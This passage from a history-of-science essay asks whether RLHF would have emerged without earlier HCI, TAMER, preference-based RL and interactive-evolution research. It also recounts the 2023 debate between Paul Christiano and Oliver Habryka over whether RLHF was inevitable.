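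Merton himself warned that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which researchers had yet to identify properly. Lists of multiple discoveries leave out the scientists who tried and failed, so we don't know how many people a problem needs. If ten groups each have an independent one-in-ten chance of solving a problem in a given year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With three groups, it is about 27%. Removing a research tradition can therefore delay a discovery just by reducing the number of people working on related problems, even if none of the tradition's ideas was necessary.

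Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are probably the best-known case of independent discovery. In 1858 Wallace sent Darwin an essay with a theory of natural selection much like the one Darwin had been working on for about twenty years. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's account of Merton's argument, someone else would have developed the theory if Darwin hadn't, and Wallace almost did.

But Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, and both credited it with helping them to the idea of natural selection. Wallace's essay is good evidence that the theory didn't depend on Darwin, but we can't infer from it whether anyone would have found the theory without Malthus. Darwin argued from the way breeders improve domestic animals, while Wallace denied that domestic animals were a good guide to varieties in nature, so without Darwin the theory would probably have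 reached the public in another form. Removing the HCI tradition is more like removing Malthus than Darwin, so independent discoveries of the method are useful evidence only if the discoverers hadn't drawn on that tradition.

Philosophers disagree about whether any successful science would arrive at roughly our results or whether an equally successful one could look very different, such as a physics without quarks, an example Ian Hacking discussed. Alternatives to an engineering method are easier to imagine than alternatives to a law of nature, because several methods can do the same job. Direct Preference Optimization, for example, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

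An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough. If two people throw stones at a window, the first stone to arrive breaks it, even though the second would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, the group could have taken the reward model from TAMER without RLHF depending on TAMER, provided that another source for the idea would have existed without TAMER.

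### Without HCI research on IML

Without the HCI tradition, little in the 2017 paper would be different. The one reference that might belong to the narrow tradition, Knox and Stone's IUI paper, is about agents, and they could have submitted it to a robotics conference. The 2016 NIPS workshop would have needed another name, but most of the people on its programme worked on agents and had other reasons to meet.

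Feedback during training is a stronger candidate for HCI influence, since HCI researchers had made it central to IML and the 2017 agents did badly without it. But Christiano had already proposed training the evaluator and the system in parallel, and the experiments would have pointed the group in that direction anyway, because failures such as an agent keeping a Pong rally going indefinitely were hard to miss.

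The aim of letting non-experts teach could also have come from outside HCI. Machine learning researchers already paid people without technical training for their judgments. For instance, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had labelled the photographs in ImageNet, the dataset behind much of the progress in image recognition.

RLHF would very probably have appeared at the same time and in the same form without Crayons and its successors. This would be wrong only if that work had reached the group without leaving a trace in their references, essays or interviews, and had given them something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

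### Without learning from human reward

More would have changed if research on learning from human reward had also been missing. Researchers in that area helped organize both of the 2016 workshops, which might not have taken place without them. Leike and his co-authors would then have had to send their paper somewhere else.

The best argument that RLHF depended on this research is that people close to the project knew it well. Leike and Evans had both discussed TAMER by January 2017. Christiano associates the start of the project with his joining OpenAI full-time in 2017, so the NIPS workshop that brought the fields together in December 2016 was early enough to affect it. Unlike most of the PbRL papers, TAMER also had evidence from untrained people, which a group deciding whether to spend months on human feedback might well have wanted.

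This argument assumes that knowing about TAMER changed what the group decided to build. No document shows that it did, and Christiano's recollections count somewhat against it. He writes that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. TAMER was about eight years old by then, and evidently they remained unconvinced. He went ahead because he wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could start on its deeper problems.

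The best argument on the other side is that the group could have assembled the method without TAMER. Comparisons, short clips and a learned scoring function were available from PbRL, and a formula for turning comparisons into rewards was available from psychometrics. Christiano had already proposed the evaluator in "Efficient feedback", and he dates his first post on the topic to 2015. If he hadn't heard of TAMER by then, he came to the idea independently, much as later scientists repeated Cavendish's discoveries without knowing about them.

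This argument assumes that these alternatives didn't come from research on human reward. That is likely but unproven for Christiano, and better supported for Akrour and Wilson, who credited other sources. Su and colleagues' dialogue system is further evidence that the method didn't depend on that research, unless Su's group and Christiano's both picked up something from TAMER through Daniel's 2014 robotics paper.

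The argument against dependence is stronger overall, because RLHF depended on TAMER only if every alternative would have failed. Without TAMER, the 2017 paper would probably still have appeared in the same year, with a shorter discussion of earlier work.

### Without interactive evolution

Removing interactive evolution would have little direct effect on Christiano and colleagues' paper, which mentions it only in a parenthesis. The effect on PbRL could be larger. Marc Schoenauer, who developed Akrour's methods with him and Sebag, had long worked on evolutionary computation, and asking an expert to choose between a robot's successive attempts looks much like interactive evolution. If they got the idea there, the largest removal might also eliminate the papers that Christiano's group said they followed.

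PbRL would probably have emerged in some form anyway, because two groups discovered it independently. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues arrived at it in the same year as Akrour, starting from research on predicting rankings, though their program didn't use feedback from an expert. Without Akrour's papers, it might have taken longer for anyone to ask a person which of two runs was better.

Christiano would still have had a choice between comparisons and scores. With no PbRL algorithm to follow, the group might have tried scores first. Scores did badly in the 2017 robotics tests, so the group might have switched to comparisons after a few months. This is the most likely way for any of the removals to change a working part of the method, and it requires an influence on Akrour and his co-authors that they didn't report.

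### Effects that are harder to see

Christiano considered using only synthetic feedback in the first experiments, without human raters, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. Using only synthetic feedback would have ruled out the backflip, though the algorithm could have been the same.

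Christiano doesn't say why Amodei thought so. If earlier studies with human trainers had impressed Amodei, then those studies made the 2017 paper more persuasive without changing its algorithm. But even without those studies, a researcher who wants to show that people can train an agent has an obvious reason to use people.

Earlier work may also have made human feedback more acceptable as a research subject. Merton pointed out that scientists often overlook a discovery the first time, so repeating it can be useful because it gives the idea another chance to be noticed. TAMER, PbRL and Su's dialogue system may have given learned models of human judgment more chances to be noticed. The scepticism Christiano met suggests that they had limited success among machine learning researchers. The one NeurIPS reviewer who named a predecessor named a PbRL paper, which suggests that PbRL alone would have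 made the subject familiar enough to publish.

With less research on human reward, fewer people would have had experience running studies with trainers. This would have mattered little to the 2017 paper, since none of its authors whose backgrounds are easy to trace had trained in that field. It might have mattered more later, because the 2022 work on regret by Knox and his co-authors came from researchers who had been studying trainers for more than a decade.

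The effect on the default form of feedback is harder to predict. Without Crayons' painted corrections and TAMER's live scores, comparisons might have seemed the obvious choice sooner. Researchers might also have had fewer alternatives when comparisons caused problems, though Ziegler and colleagues thought of asking raters for corrections without citing any HCI work.

### The 2023 dispute over Christiano's group

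A related argument took place in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano was defending his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had sped up the development of dangerous AI. One of his points was that RLHF was becoming more valuable commercially, which made it "increasingly overdetermined" that people would have built it anyway.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where Christiano posted the essay, disagreed. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and argued that if RLHF had been bound to happen, other labs focused on capabilities would already have had it. The only one he knew of was Anthropic, which he discounted because many of the same people worked there.

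Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka said he would give more weight to RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano hadn't influenced.

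They also disagreed about how much RLHF had added. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, because people were mostly responding to a better underlying model that was easy to use. Habryka later took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But another commenter had only guessed that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF. Others thought the company had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

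Christiano traced part of the disagreement to a difference in outlook. He tended to think that "fundamentals matter more", and he thought Habryka saw events as more contingent and random. The philosophers disagreed about science in much the same way, and the facts about ChatGPT were unlikely to resolve Christiano and Habryka's difference in outlook.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have built RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that it matters whether something happens sooner or in a different way. In October 2023, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that RLHF was a natural step that he pretty much expected to happen at some point, and that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". He was therefore claiming that RLHF would have come later without his group.

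Some of the evidence Habryka wanted exists in Nguyen's work on translation and Su's work on dialogue systems. Neither shows any sign of influence from Christiano's group. But neither included the whole method, so this work supports Christiano's view that someone else would have developed it, but doesn't show how soon.

The dispute between Christiano and Habryka doesn't settle what RLHF owed to the HCI tradition, because they were imagining a world without certain people but with all the earlier research, including TAMER. Even if Habryka is right that only safety-minded researchers would have built RLHF, they might have done it without TAMER. If Christiano is right that others would have built it, those others might have learned how from TAMER.

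The HCI tradition, broadly defined, could matter more if Christiano's group was replaceable. Without the 2017 paper, *Deep TAMER* might have been that year's best-known method for training a deep network on human judgments. Researchers who later turned to language models might then have started from live scores instead of comparisons.
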